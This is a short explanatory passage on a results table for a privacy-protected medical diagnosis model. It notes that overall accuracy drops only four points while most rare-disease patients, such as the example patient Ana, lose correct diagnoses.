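The "target" row would show someone comparing this model with a federated one that the two methods protect different things and shouldn't be ranked by a single number. The "utility" row matters most to patients like Ana. The overall loss is only four percentage points, but most of the patients with rare diseases whom the unprotected model would have diagnosed correctly no longer get the right diagnosis, so Ana may prefer the less private model.
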